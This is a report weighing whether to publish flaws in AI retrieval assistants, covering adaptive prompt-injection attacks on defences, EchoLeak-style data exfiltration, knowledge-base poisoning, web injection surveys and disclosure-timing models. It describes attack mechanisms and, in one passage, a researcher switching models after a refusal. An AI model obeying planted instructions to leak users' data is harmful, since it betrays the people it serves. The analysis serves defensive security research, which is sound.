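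A fixed test measures the average success rate of attacks that someone has already collected. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the most successful attack they can find, which can work almost every time even when the average is close to 0. The collected attacks are also old, and people saved them because they worked on earlier models. The defence's developers may have trained it on the same or similar texts.

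In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, using methods adapted to each one. In the automated attacks, a program proposed an attack, scored how close it came to working, revised it and tried again. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defences by hand. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12 defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

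The table gives their results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
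| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On a fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. On a selection of the scenarios, the human competitors, as a group, succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

The tests by Nasr and colleagues were demanding because they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, for detectors, gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score, which an outsider may not get from a hosted product. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the percentages across defences, because the test tasks differed. Microsoft, which developed Spotlighting, uses it as one of several layers of defence, so the 95% figure doesn't mean that 95% of attacks on Copilot would steal data.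 Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attackers, because they take few resources to run.

The findings weaken the case for publishing attack texts, since a defence that blocks last year's texts may fail against someone who studies the defence itself, but they strengthen the case for publishing methods, which developers can use to generate fresh attacks on new defences. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse their algorithm, but argue that keeping it private would be more dangerous because companies would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. They don't measure either risk. Their argument is still persuasive for the defences they studied, because the developers had published claims of near-complete protection that others might have relied on.

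Researchers can also get realistic attacks without publishing a flaw in a live product. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, more than 800 people attacked a set of defences, and Microsoft released over 370,000 of their prompts. Large vendors can generate their own attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, built partly because searching by hand was slow. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more often against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Published methods therefore probably matter most to university researchers and small vendors, who can't afford to build such a system from scratch.

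Research on knowledge-base poisoning relies heavily on one published attack, PoisonedRAG. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) takes its set-up from PoisonedRAG, including the stores of Wikipedia passages, and tests a new poisoning attack on eight defences, most from 2025, and on an undefended system. The new attack and the older ones it is compared with use the same questions, false answers and number of planted passages, so a difference in their success is more likely to come from the attack itself.

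Researchers who share a set-up also share its assumptions, such as that the attacker can get the planted passages into the store. OpenRAG-Soc, a 2026 benchmark by Guo and Wei, covers more of the path, from importing a document through retrieval to the answer. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses it as the model for the setting of its own defence, a small detector that a company can run locally. It also cites a 2023 comparison of five types of attack and ten defences, which found that many simple filters gave limited protection against stronger attacks. A new detector has to be tested against attackers who adapt to it before anyone can say that it does better than those filters.

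### Specific fixes and structural change

Similar flaws keep returning, although they should become less common if publication teaches vendors to build safer products. Willison had already seen EchoLeak's basic method in a dozen products, and more Copilot flaws followed. In January 2026, seven months after Aim published its report on EchoLeak, a planted email made the email assistant Superhuman AI send out the contents of dozens of other messages. Willison (2026) explains that Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also accepted submitted data. EchoLeak had got past Microsoft's list of permitted addresses in much the same way. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly, but its developers could have looked for it as soon as they read the report.

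A company may not carry a solution over from one product to the next. Willison (2025) notes that Google listed data exfiltration through prompt injection as a "known issue" in Antigravity, its coding tool, a few months after explaining how Gemini blocked one form of it. Google said it was working on a fix but would not pay bounties for reports of the problem in the meantime. A critic could fairly conclude from this that publication leads to repairs in individual products and little else.

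Supporters of publication can reply that some vendors have changed the design of their products in ways that match attacks researchers had already described. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses one such change from 2026. OpenAI uses a web crawler to build a list of known addresses and blocks its agents from opening any others. If a planted instruction makes the model put private data into a new address, the request fails. The block works however the attacker phrases the instruction, unlike a filter for one wording.

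Anthropic restricted Claude in a similar way. According to Willison, Claude's tool for fetching web pages opens only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. He was impressed by the design, but the researcher Ayush Paul later found a flaw in it.

OpenAI's restriction leaves a smaller leak, because the agent's choice of permitted address can still reveal information to an attacker. With *N* permitted addresses, each visit reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 addresses. Two visits could then reveal a six-digit login code, but a page of 3,000 characters, at five bits each, would take about 1,500 visits. The restriction makes it much harder to steal whole documents but does less to protect short secrets. Rehberger suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make the remaining leak harder to use.

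Attackers also move to routes that a restriction doesn't cover. After Google had limited images and links in Gemini's answers, Tenable's *The Trifecta* looked for a way to send data out through one of Gemini's tools. This supports both sides, because Google's restrictions were strong enough that Tenable looked for another route, but Gemini still had other functions that might send data to a stranger.

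Publication's contribution to these designs is less certain. Rehberger described leaks through web addresses in 2023, and OpenAI's restriction addresses the same problem, so public research probably influenced it. But OpenAI also received private reports and tested its own products, and the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed. Microsoft's decision to block image leaks has the clearest documented cause, a private report from Rehberger.

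The reply is weaker when the defence is to limit what an assistant can read. Vendors offer such limits, but a RAG product is useful because it reads widely, and there is little evidence that published attacks have persuaded customers to accept narrower access. Microsoft is working on a more ambitious design called FIDES, which controls how information from different sources can flow through an AI agent. In 2025 Microsoft described it as research towards future defences, not as a protection that Copilot customers already had.

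Publication has changed products least for attacks that aim to produce a false answer rather than steal data. Restrictions on outgoing requests don't stop a system from repeating the wrong delivery date from a planted document. PoisonedRAG has led to many research defences, but Google and Microsoft describe no comparable barrier in their products against documents that merely contain false information.

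## The argument that publication helps attackers

Critics of detailed publication argue that it saves attackers most of the work, gives them a method to try on products whose makers haven't been warned, and keeps helping them after the vendor has fixed the original flaw. Aim's researchers spent about three months finding EchoLeak, but a reader can learn the method from their report in an afternoon. Google's staff use such write-ups to test Gemini, but attackers can read them too.

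This argument is stronger for RAG products than for most software, because an injection is often a few sentences of ordinary language. Someone who can't program could copy one, change the company's name and send it.

A fix to a RAG system also does less to make the attack method obsolete. Once customers have patched a memory bug, its exploit is useless against them, but Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak left the underlying weakness in place in Copilot and in every other assistant that reads email from strangers. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company solves and moves on from. Pchelnikau, in *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, lists the technique as still active against other RAG applications in January 2026, though an entry on one person's website is weak evidence. The Superhuman AI leak is a better example, because anyone who had read Aim's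 report could have thought to look for it.

Still, a published injection may not work on another product. *The Devil is in the Context*, by researchers mostly at Microsoft, argues that an attack's success depends on what the user asked for and how the system is built. An email asking for details of a stock market listing may be legitimate from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. Instructions that take effect weeks later can work on an assistant with long-term memory, but not on a tool that summarises one document at a time. So an attacker can usually reuse the idea but has to adapt it to the new product.

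### Injections on the public web

One way to test the argument is to see whether attackers use what researchers publish. Google searched for common injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering 2 to 3 billion web pages. Most matches came from articles about injection, so Google had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

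Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to help or deter AI systems. A few tried to steal data, but these were crude, and the example Google shows was a website author's experiment. The most direct evidence against the critics is that Google didn't see significant use of the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

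Google saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. But it gives no totals, so the rise could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague searched about half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added results from two services that scan the internet for servers, then reviewed all 31,206 matches, some of them in groups. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

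Only 13 of these injections were written to extract private information, and nine of those targeted just the system's standing instructions. Nearly 8,900 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing content, 3,100 to expose bots and 1,500 to promote something. An injection could count in more than one group. Many of the people who plant injections are therefore website owners who object to AI systems reading their pages.

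The study also supports the claim that injections are easy to copy. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the texts into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of all cases. But website owners were copying simple stock phrases, which don't work well. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the injections succeeded at most 8% of the time. That rate was for smaller models given plain text, and it fell to about 1% or less when the input included the page's structure.

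Both searches would miss an attack like EchoLeak, because they started from known phrases and Aim had written its email to read like an ordinary request to an employee. They also covered only public web pages, whereas an attacker who wants one company's files would probably send an email. The results show that few people were pasting data-theft prompts onto websites, but they are much weaker evidence about targeted theft.

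Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already in place, which is also how Reprompt began. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group.

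Microsoft traced the spread to free tools that generate these links, which their makers market to website owners as a way to get cited by AI. This fits the worry about automated tools, because a marketing department could use one without understanding the attack. However, Microsoft doesn't say the makers got the idea from a security researcher's disclosure, and they may have worked it out from the link feature itself.

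In one case, criminals seem to have adopted a technique that AI security researchers made famous. The technique, which Rehberger used in his 2024 attack on Copilot, relies on characters that software can read but people can't see. Microsoft's detector for hidden instructions in email matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day (Microsoft, 2026). The campaign behind the increase sent up to 2.37 million messages a day and used the technique heavily for about three months.

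The messages Microsoft sampled were fraudulent offers of business finance and contained no instructions to an AI. The senders had put invisible characters inside words that email filters look for. Spammers have used other invisible characters this way for years, so the senders may not have needed the research, although Microsoft thinks it drew attention to this particular set. The research helped defenders too, since Microsoft found the campaign with a detector built to catch prompt injection. Microsoft's other protections flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters.

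### Why nobody has seen attacks on Copilot

Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used EchoLeak or SearchLeak before its disclosure. This is some evidence that attackers had not been using these flaws for months, since that would probably have led to at least a rumour.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence, because Microsoft holds most of the records and has a commercial interest in what they show. Outsiders had little chance of noticing an attack, since Copilot searches a mailbox for an attacker the same way it routinely does for the employee.

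Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers used a flaw, and that outsiders would notice such an attack one time in ten. Hearing of no attack should lower the estimate only to about 18%. If outsiders would notice nine times in ten, it should lower the estimate to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but Copilot is probably closer to the first case.

Customers are getting slightly more information about attempted attacks. In 2026 Microsoft announced that its email security product would label messages it identifies as prompt injection, with the rollout due to finish by early September. A company on one of the more expensive plans can now count the attempts the product recognises. But EchoLeak got past a classifier, so the count may leave out the attacks that matter most.

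### Langflow and Flowise

Outsiders can see attacks on self-hosted tools much more easily, and they have seen many. Langflow and Flowise are open-source programs for building AI applications, including RAG systems, from ready-made parts. Because customers run these programs on their own servers, security firms can set up decoy copies, called honeypots, and watch what attackers do to them.

A critical flaw in Langflow (CVE-2026-33017), made public on 17 March 2026, let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. According to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026), the security firm Sysdig recorded the first attempt on its honeypots within 20 hours and the first successful theft of data shortly before 25 hours had passed. An administrator who read the advisory the morning after it came out might have had only a few hours to act.

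Flowise had a flaw of the highest severity that let attackers run their own code. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) dates the public record to 22 September 2025, and SecurityWeek reports that Flowise released a fix the same month. The security firm VulnCheck detected the first exploitation in early April 2026, more than six months later. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon as saying that the activity came from a single internet address and that 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise were reachable online. She did not say how many of those were still unpatched.

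Publication clearly helped the attackers of Langflow, since they struck within a day. The delay for Flowise is harder to interpret. Attackers needed an access token, a kind of password for software, which may have made the flaw less attractive. Earlier attacks may also have missed VulnCheck's decoys, so the gap was at most six months. Either way, customers who installed the fix in the first few months were safe from the attack that VulnCheck saw.

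In both cases, attackers exploited ordinary web application bugs in the software around the model, not prompt injection. The cases are strong evidence that publishing a flaw in self-hosted RAG software puts customers who are slow to patch at risk, but they are little evidence about whether publishing a prompt injection does. The contrast with Copilot may also partly reflect what security firms can observe, since they can put a decoy copy of Flowise on the internet but can't run their own Copilot.

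### The dispute over the 90-day deadline

In May 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, declared the 90-day disclosure deadline dead. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions behind the deadline that he thinks AI has made false: that the finder is probably the only one who knows of the flaw, that any other finder will take their time, that the vendor has a head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

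When he reported a flaw that let people take goods from an online shop without paying, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. He then used a language model to help him write a working exploit from published patches for React, a widely used framework for building websites. This took 30 minutes, where specialists once needed days.

His third case involves Linux. A team using AI found a serious flaw after about an hour of scanning and published it in late April. Attackers were using it within days. A week later, Hyunwoo Kim and the organisations that distribute Linux agreed to a five-day embargo on a related flaw. Someone else published that flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

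Anand concludes that vendors should fix critical flaws immediately, researchers should push for shorter deadlines, and administrators should install patches as soon as they come out. His examples are striking, but he chose them for that reason. The React exploit could only crash an application, and he tested it on his own machine. The shop had known about its flaw since March and hadn't fixed it, so that case is also evidence of an unusually slow vendor.

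Other evidence supports his point about speed. *$ cat bugs.txt*, the security firm Calif's list of its own work, includes an AI's unassisted analysis of an already patched Apple flaw, and an exploit for a mail server that took one prompt and 101 minutes. Willison quotes a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, fully took over a program in 4% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%, and earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. If attackers can download such models for free, a vendor can't stop them from generating exploits by making its own model refuse.

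Madhavapeddy, who worries about AI agents using public clues, may have seen something like this. Willison reports that Madhavapeddy's website received suspicious requests about ten minutes after developers of the OCaml programming language shared a patch for discussion. Public websites get such requests all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. But Madhavapeddy also had his own AI agents find flaws from slight hints, and when one of Anthropic's models refused the task, he switched to a DeepSeek model.

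Even a demonstration without code can speed attackers up. During the PHP leak in October, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation said the video contributed to faster development of other exploits. The video revealed only a few details, so a researcher who blacks out the crucial text in a recording may still reveal more than they realize.

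Not everyone who accepts these facts accepts Anand's remedy. Madhavapeddy thinks open-source projects need new procedures for embargoes. OpenAI's five-stage plan, written after PHP, keeps the embargo. Even a short embargo can help defenders. Davidson (2025) writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that he reported a serious React flaw on 29 November 2025 and that the patch came out on 3 December. CyberScoop reports that hosting companies used those four days to put protections in place for their customers.

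A fast fix can also be incomplete. The following week, React (2025) announced two more flaws, which researchers had found while trying to break the first patch. Everyone who had updated had to update again, although the first patch still blocked the most serious attack. If Microsoft had announced its first attempt to fix EchoLeak as complete, customers would have trusted a product that still had problems.

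Anand wrote about software in general, and his four points apply unevenly to RAG products.

| Assumption Anand rejects | Self-hosted RAG tool | Fully hosted RAG product |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finder knows | Doubtful, because anyone can scan open code with AI | Doubtful, because anyone with an account can experiment, but outsiders can't read the code |
| Other finders will be slow | Doubtful for popular tools | More plausible if the vendor limits or notices repeated attempts |
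| The vendor has a head start | A public code change or a leak can end it | Holds unless the news leaks, because outsiders can't watch the repair |
| Turning a patch into an exploit takes days | No longer safe to assume | Doesn't matter, because no customer receives a patch and all are protected at once |

His claim about 30-minute exploits matters most to companies that run Langflow or Flowise. It doesn't apply to a fully hosted product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, since an attacker has no patch to give the AI. It applies partly to products that combine a hosted model with a program that customers install, such as the GitHub agents that Guan attacked.

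A detailed report on a hosted product can still expose its competitors' customers to attack, just as a patch exposes people who are slow to install it. An attacker could give Aim's report to an AI and ask it to look for the same pattern in another assistant. Dissimilar products are protected by the work of adapting the attack to them, but that may soon take little effort, since Nasr and colleagues have already shown that a program can revise an injection automatically until it works. I've seen no report of attackers using a report this way against a deployed RAG product, but the outsiders who might report it lack records, as they do with EchoLeak.

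### Rediscovery

The main reply to critics of publication is that attackers will find the flaw anyway. If so, keeping quiet protects nobody for long and leaves customers unaware of the danger. The strength of this reply depends on how often different people find the same flaw independently.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often outsiders independently discover a known flaw in ordinary software, and got quite different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. For Android, about 20% of flaws were rediscovered within 90 days.

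The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of flaws. RAND's exploits belonged to people who had chosen them for use in attacks and kept them secret, while public bug records include many flaws that are easy to find. During a 90-day embargo, someone else would discover about 1.4% of flaws at RAND's rate and one in five at the Android rate. At either rate, most flaws stayed secret long enough for a vendor to fix them, so in 2017 the reply was weak for any single flaw.

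AI has probably raised these rates, but the newer evidence consists of individual cases. Ten other people reported Anand's shop flaw, or about one every four days. Calif and OpenAI found an exploitable PHP flaw on the same day in August, and Wiz found it eight days later, according to the timeline that Willison reproduces. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said on Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month. About three-quarters contained something worth looking at. He was counting reports, not duplicates, but more people searching the same code will find the same flaws more often.

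AI could find these flaws by reading code or testing a simple website. Outsiders can't read a hosted assistant's code, and its answers vary, so finding a complete chain like EchoLeak may still take months. Some parts are much easier to find. Varonis discovered Copilot's undocumented setting by asking Copilot, and Meged found a flaw in Google's agent independently of Guan. Attackers don't need to rediscover the general method, because Greshake and colleagues published it in 2023.

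Rediscovery is also a better argument for fixing a flaw quickly than for publishing everything about it. An attacker who finds a flaw alone will probably use it quietly against a few targets, while a published exploit can reach thousands of people at once. Davidson held back his own React exploit until about 30 hours after the patch, when someone else's had been circulating for several hours. That gave defenders roughly a day, which is not long, but Langflow's users would have needed that time.

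Vendors such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI know how often two researchers send them the same flaw and how many days apart the reports arrive. They could settle much of this for hosted products by publishing those figures. Researchers deciding how long to wait would then no longer have to rely on rates for Android from a decade ago.

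## Weighing publication for a particular flaw

A researcher has to decide flaw by flaw whether to publish, usually without the vendor's records or a reliable figure for how often others rediscover such flaws. The researcher can still estimate how much publication would help attackers, how much it would help defenders, and how long customers would stay exposed afterwards. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, developed a way to compare the first two.

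### When secrecy works

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses a pit covered by leaves to explain when hidden defences work. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may fall in, but anyone who sees this happen will walk around it next time and can tell others. The pit therefore works much better against a first attack than against later ones. The defender can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. A hidden camera stays useful for longer because it can record many trespassers without any of them learning where it is.

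Attackers can easily try most software again and again, so secrecy usually protects software less than it protects a military base. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes an exchange in which Dave Aitel objected that attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire replied that they may not be able to if the program runs on someone else's system.

Hosted RAG products fall somewhere between these positions. An attacker can't install Microsoft 365 Copilot, but they can pay for an account, fill a mailbox with invented documents and rehearse an attack there. The vendor can respond by changing its filters without notice. Secrecy protects a self-hosted tool less, because an attacker can run a private copy for months without anyone noticing.

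Swire later turned this reasoning into a model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. It is based on how much attackers would learn from disclosure that they wouldn't otherwise have seen, and how much disclosure would improve the defence, either by teaching defenders how to fix the flaw or by alerting more of them to it. Rating each as low or high gives four cases. The names in the table are Swire's, but the RAG examples are not.

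| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | RAG example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source | Low | High | After a hosted fix, a notice of which feature was at fault and for how long |
| Military/Intelligence | High | Low | Working attack text for a flaw that nobody can fix yet |
| Information Sharing | High | High | Full details of a flaw that several vendors share and can each repair |
| Public Domain | Low | Low | One more demonstration that assistants may obey instructions in email |

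In the Information Sharing case, it makes sense to tell the defenders and nobody else, provided that the researcher can reach them privately.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praises the paper but calls its model only "semi-mathematical", because it ranks effects as high or low without numbers. This is a limitation, since two publications that both rank high for helping attackers and for helping defenders could have opposite overall results. A flaw can also change category over time. The full details of EchoLeak would have helped attackers far more in April 2025, before Microsoft finished the repair, than in June.

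Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to impose a defence. This describes self-hosted RAG tools well. The developers of an open-source search library don't know everyone who runs it, so they can reach all its users only through a public notice. A hosted assistant is closer to the military case, because the vendor can repair it for every customer without telling any of them. Publishing a flaw in a hosted assistant before it is fixed therefore helps customers mainly by putting pressure on the vendor, and it helps them little if the vendor is already working as fast as it can.

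### How easily defenders can fix the flaw

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research reduces misuse. The year before, OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, and both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that those arguments may not apply to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a vendor can write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. But when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice to steal money, they exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no vendor can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases.

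They were writing about people who use AI to carry out attacks, whereas attacks on RAG systems target an AI product. Their conclusion doesn't carry over directly, but two of their questions are useful here. Can a superficial change remove the weakness, or is it part of the design? And can someone make the change centrally, or do many people have to adopt it?

In EchoLeak's case, Microsoft could close the route through Teams by making a small, central change, but the underlying weakness is part of the design. That weakness resembles another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, in which the researcher Matt Blaze showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and every building would have had to change its own locks. Fixing the assistant's weakness by keeping it away from outside mail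 would likewise require the company to give up something useful.

Knowledge-base poisoning most resembles the social problems that worried Shevlane and Dafoe. A company can limit who adds documents to the knowledge base, but someone still has to judge which of those contributors to believe.

Shevlane and Dafoe also consider which attackers gain most from publication. The most skilled can find the flaw themselves and the least skilled can't use what they read, so those in between gain the most. Ready-made exploits, including injections in plain language, extend this group to less skilled people. Withholding the exact text therefore mainly slows unskilled attackers, while skilled ones may need only a description of the method.

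Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could make it. They do consider the chance that attackers will find the flaw independently, because researchers can't prevent that by withholding it.

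### A worked example

Suppose a flaw lets outsiders steal data from an AI assistant, and a researcher reports it to the vendor on day 0. All numbers here are invented. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know about it carry out 0.1 attacks a day. After publication, there are 5 attacks a day until customers are safe. A vendor under no pressure finishes the fix on day 300, so if the researcher publishes nothing, there are 300 × 0.1 = 30 attacks.

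If the researcher publishes everything on day 90, nine attacks will already have occurred. With a hosted product, the vendor might respond with a fix in 2 days, which allows 10 more attacks, for a total of 19. With a self-hosted product, customers might stay exposed for 60 days while the vendor writes the fix and they install it, which allows 300 more attacks, for a total of 309. Publication on day 90 therefore prevents 11 attacks on the hosted product but adds 279 on the self-hosted one.

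The break-even point is the length of exposure after publication at which publishing and staying silent lead to the same number of attacks. Let *s* be the daily attacks in secret and *p* the daily attacks after publication. The researcher publishes on day *T*, customers then stay exposed for *d* days, and without publication the fix would arrive on day *F*. Publication does less harm if

*sT* + *pd* < *sF*, or *d* < *s*(*F* − *T*) / *p*.

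In the example, the limit is 0.1 × (300 − 90) / 5 = 4.2 days. A hosted vendor can sometimes meet it, but customers who must install a fix themselves usually can't.

Threatening to publish can work better than publishing. If the vendor knows about the 90-day deadline and finishes a hosted fix on day 80, there are only 8 attacks. The researcher can then publish without exposing that vendor's customers to this flaw.

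The table shows how rediscovery and withheld detail change the break-even point.

| Change to the example | Attacks without publication | Break-even exposure after day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 4.2 days |
| A 10% chance that another attacker finds the flaw on day 100 and adds 0.9 attacks a day | 48 on average | 7.8 days |
| The researcher withholds enough detail to keep attacks to 1 a day | 30 | 21 days |
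| Both | 48 on average | 39 days |

The 10% roughly matches the 2017 estimate by Herr, Schneier and Morris that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered each year, scaled to the 210 days between publication and the late fix. It is probably too high here because not everyone who finds a flaw is an attacker, although AI may have raised the rate since 2017. But even if another attacker were certain to find the flaw on day 100, the break-even point would be only 40.2 days, so publishing everything would still be worse for customers who stayed exposed for 60 days.

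Withholding detail cuts the total for self-hosted customers from 309 attacks to 69, which is still more than the 30 they would suffer if the researcher stayed silent. With less detail in public, the vendor may also feel less pressure to fix the flaw quickly. If a hosted vendor takes 10 days instead of 2, with 1 attack a day instead of 5, the total is 19 again, so withholding detail has not reduced the number of attacks.

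Suppose four other hosted assistants have the same flaw, and each also suffers 0.1 attacks a day. If the researcher stays silent for 300 days, the five products together suffer 150 attacks. If the researcher warns only the first vendor and publishes on day 90, the other four may need 20 days to respond. Each of those four suffers 9 attacks before publication and 100 after it, which brings the total for all five to 455. If the researcher privately warns all five and each needs only 2 days after publication to respond, the total is 95. These figures assume that none of the warnings leaks.

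Staying silent also does harm if the other vendors never learn of the flaw. At 0.1 attacks a day, a product whose vendor was never warned would take 1,090 days, or about three years, to suffer as many attacks as publication would cause (109). A researcher who expects a design to stay in use for many years therefore has more reason to publish than the 300-day comparison suggests.

Some evidence on timing comes from ordinary software. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics used security alerts from 960 firms and found that attacks began and ended sooner under full disclosure, while the total number of attacks was about the same as under limited disclosure. A similar total can still be worse for customers if the attacks hit more of them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure increased the share of potential targets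 that attackers reached. Neither result gives a daily rate for RAG products, and the firms' alerts came from systems that detect known attacks. Such systems may not recognise a persuasive email to an assistant.

### What the sum leaves out

The worked example counts every attack equally and ignores everything else. Giving more weight to the theft of medical records than to the theft of a lunch menu would make it more realistic, but the decision would still be judged only by its results. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) calls this approach consequentialist and contrasts it with deontological ethics, which focuses on people's duties and the rights others hold against them.

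To show how the consequentialist and deontological views can disagree, they imagine researchers who find a flaw in a medical implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the implant, and by assumption nobody will exploit the flaw. If the researchers tell the public, some patients will be frightened and may have the implant removed. A consequentialist would therefore keep quiet. On the deontological view, patients have a right to make an informed choice, so the researchers should tell them, even if most would prefer not to know.

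Customers of a RAG product have a similar claim. A law firm that connects an assistant to its clients' files during an embargo takes on a risk that the vendor and the researcher know about but the firm doesn't. Even if no attack follows and there is no harm to count, the firm has lost the chance to decide whether to take that risk. Its clients had even less say, since they may not know that the firm uses an assistant. Respecting this right means telling the firm what data is at risk and what it can switch off, which doesn't require publishing working attack text. Kohno and colleagues add that if publication leads to more attacks, the rights of those victims count too, so a right to know doesn't by itself determine whether to publish.

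Promises create another duty. Kohno and colleagues imagine a conference reviewer who has promised to keep submissions confidential and then reads about a serious flaw in their employer's product. A consequentialist would tell the employer because millions of users are at risk. A deontologist would keep the promise because peer review couldn't work if reviewers broke confidentiality whenever they thought they had a good reason.

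A researcher may face the same choice if they promise one vendor that they will tell nobody about a flaw, then discover that a competitor's assistant has it too. Warning the competitor might prevent attacks, but vendors would be less willing to share drafts and test results with researchers who broke such promises. A consequentialist can account for this loss of cooperation by judging the rule instead of the single case, as Kohno and colleagues explain. Researchers can more easily avoid the conflict at the start by agreeing to an end date for the embargo and reserving the right to warn other affected vendors.

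Testing can also harm people before publication. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts ethical principles from medical research to computer research. Its principles are to respect people, do more good than harm, share burdens and benefits fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. These duties extend to people who are affected by a study without being its subjects.

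Tests of RAG products often affect people other than the researcher. Qi and colleagues, for example, extracted text from customised GPTs that other people had built. An employee's mailbox contains letters from people who never agreed to a security test, and a document planted in a shared store can end up in a colleague's answer. Researchers can avoid most of this by using their own accounts and invented documents. If real data comes out anyway, they can stop once they have enough to prove the flaw. *The Menlo Report* tells researchers to protect sensitive records for as long as they keep them, to destroy them after a reasonable period for checking the results, and to list in advance whom to notify if something goes wrong. If researchers can't reach everyone affected, they may be able to notify the service provider instead.

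The fairness principle applies to publication as well. *The Menlo Report* notes that the benefits of disclosing a flaw depend on timing, because attackers may use the details faster than defenders can respond. The researcher gets credit immediately, and a large company with security staff may install a fix that afternoon, but a small charity with a self-hosted assistant may remain exposed for weeks. Adding up the total harms and benefits gives an attack on the charity the same weight as any other, although the charity gained least from the publication.

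### Who benefits from publicity or silence

A security firm that sells protection for AI assistants gains from publishing an alarming flaw in a famous one, so it has a reason to publish early and include a dramatic demonstration. Aim and Oasis both had products to sell when they published. Their commercial interest doesn't make their findings false, and without income from those products they might not have spent months looking for flaws that vendors had missed.

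University researchers have different reasons to hurry. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, mention competition to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants. In one of the cases that Kohno and colleagues describe, a doctoral student can't graduate if a company's lawsuit blocks the paper. The supervisor then has to weigh the student's career against the safety of strangers.

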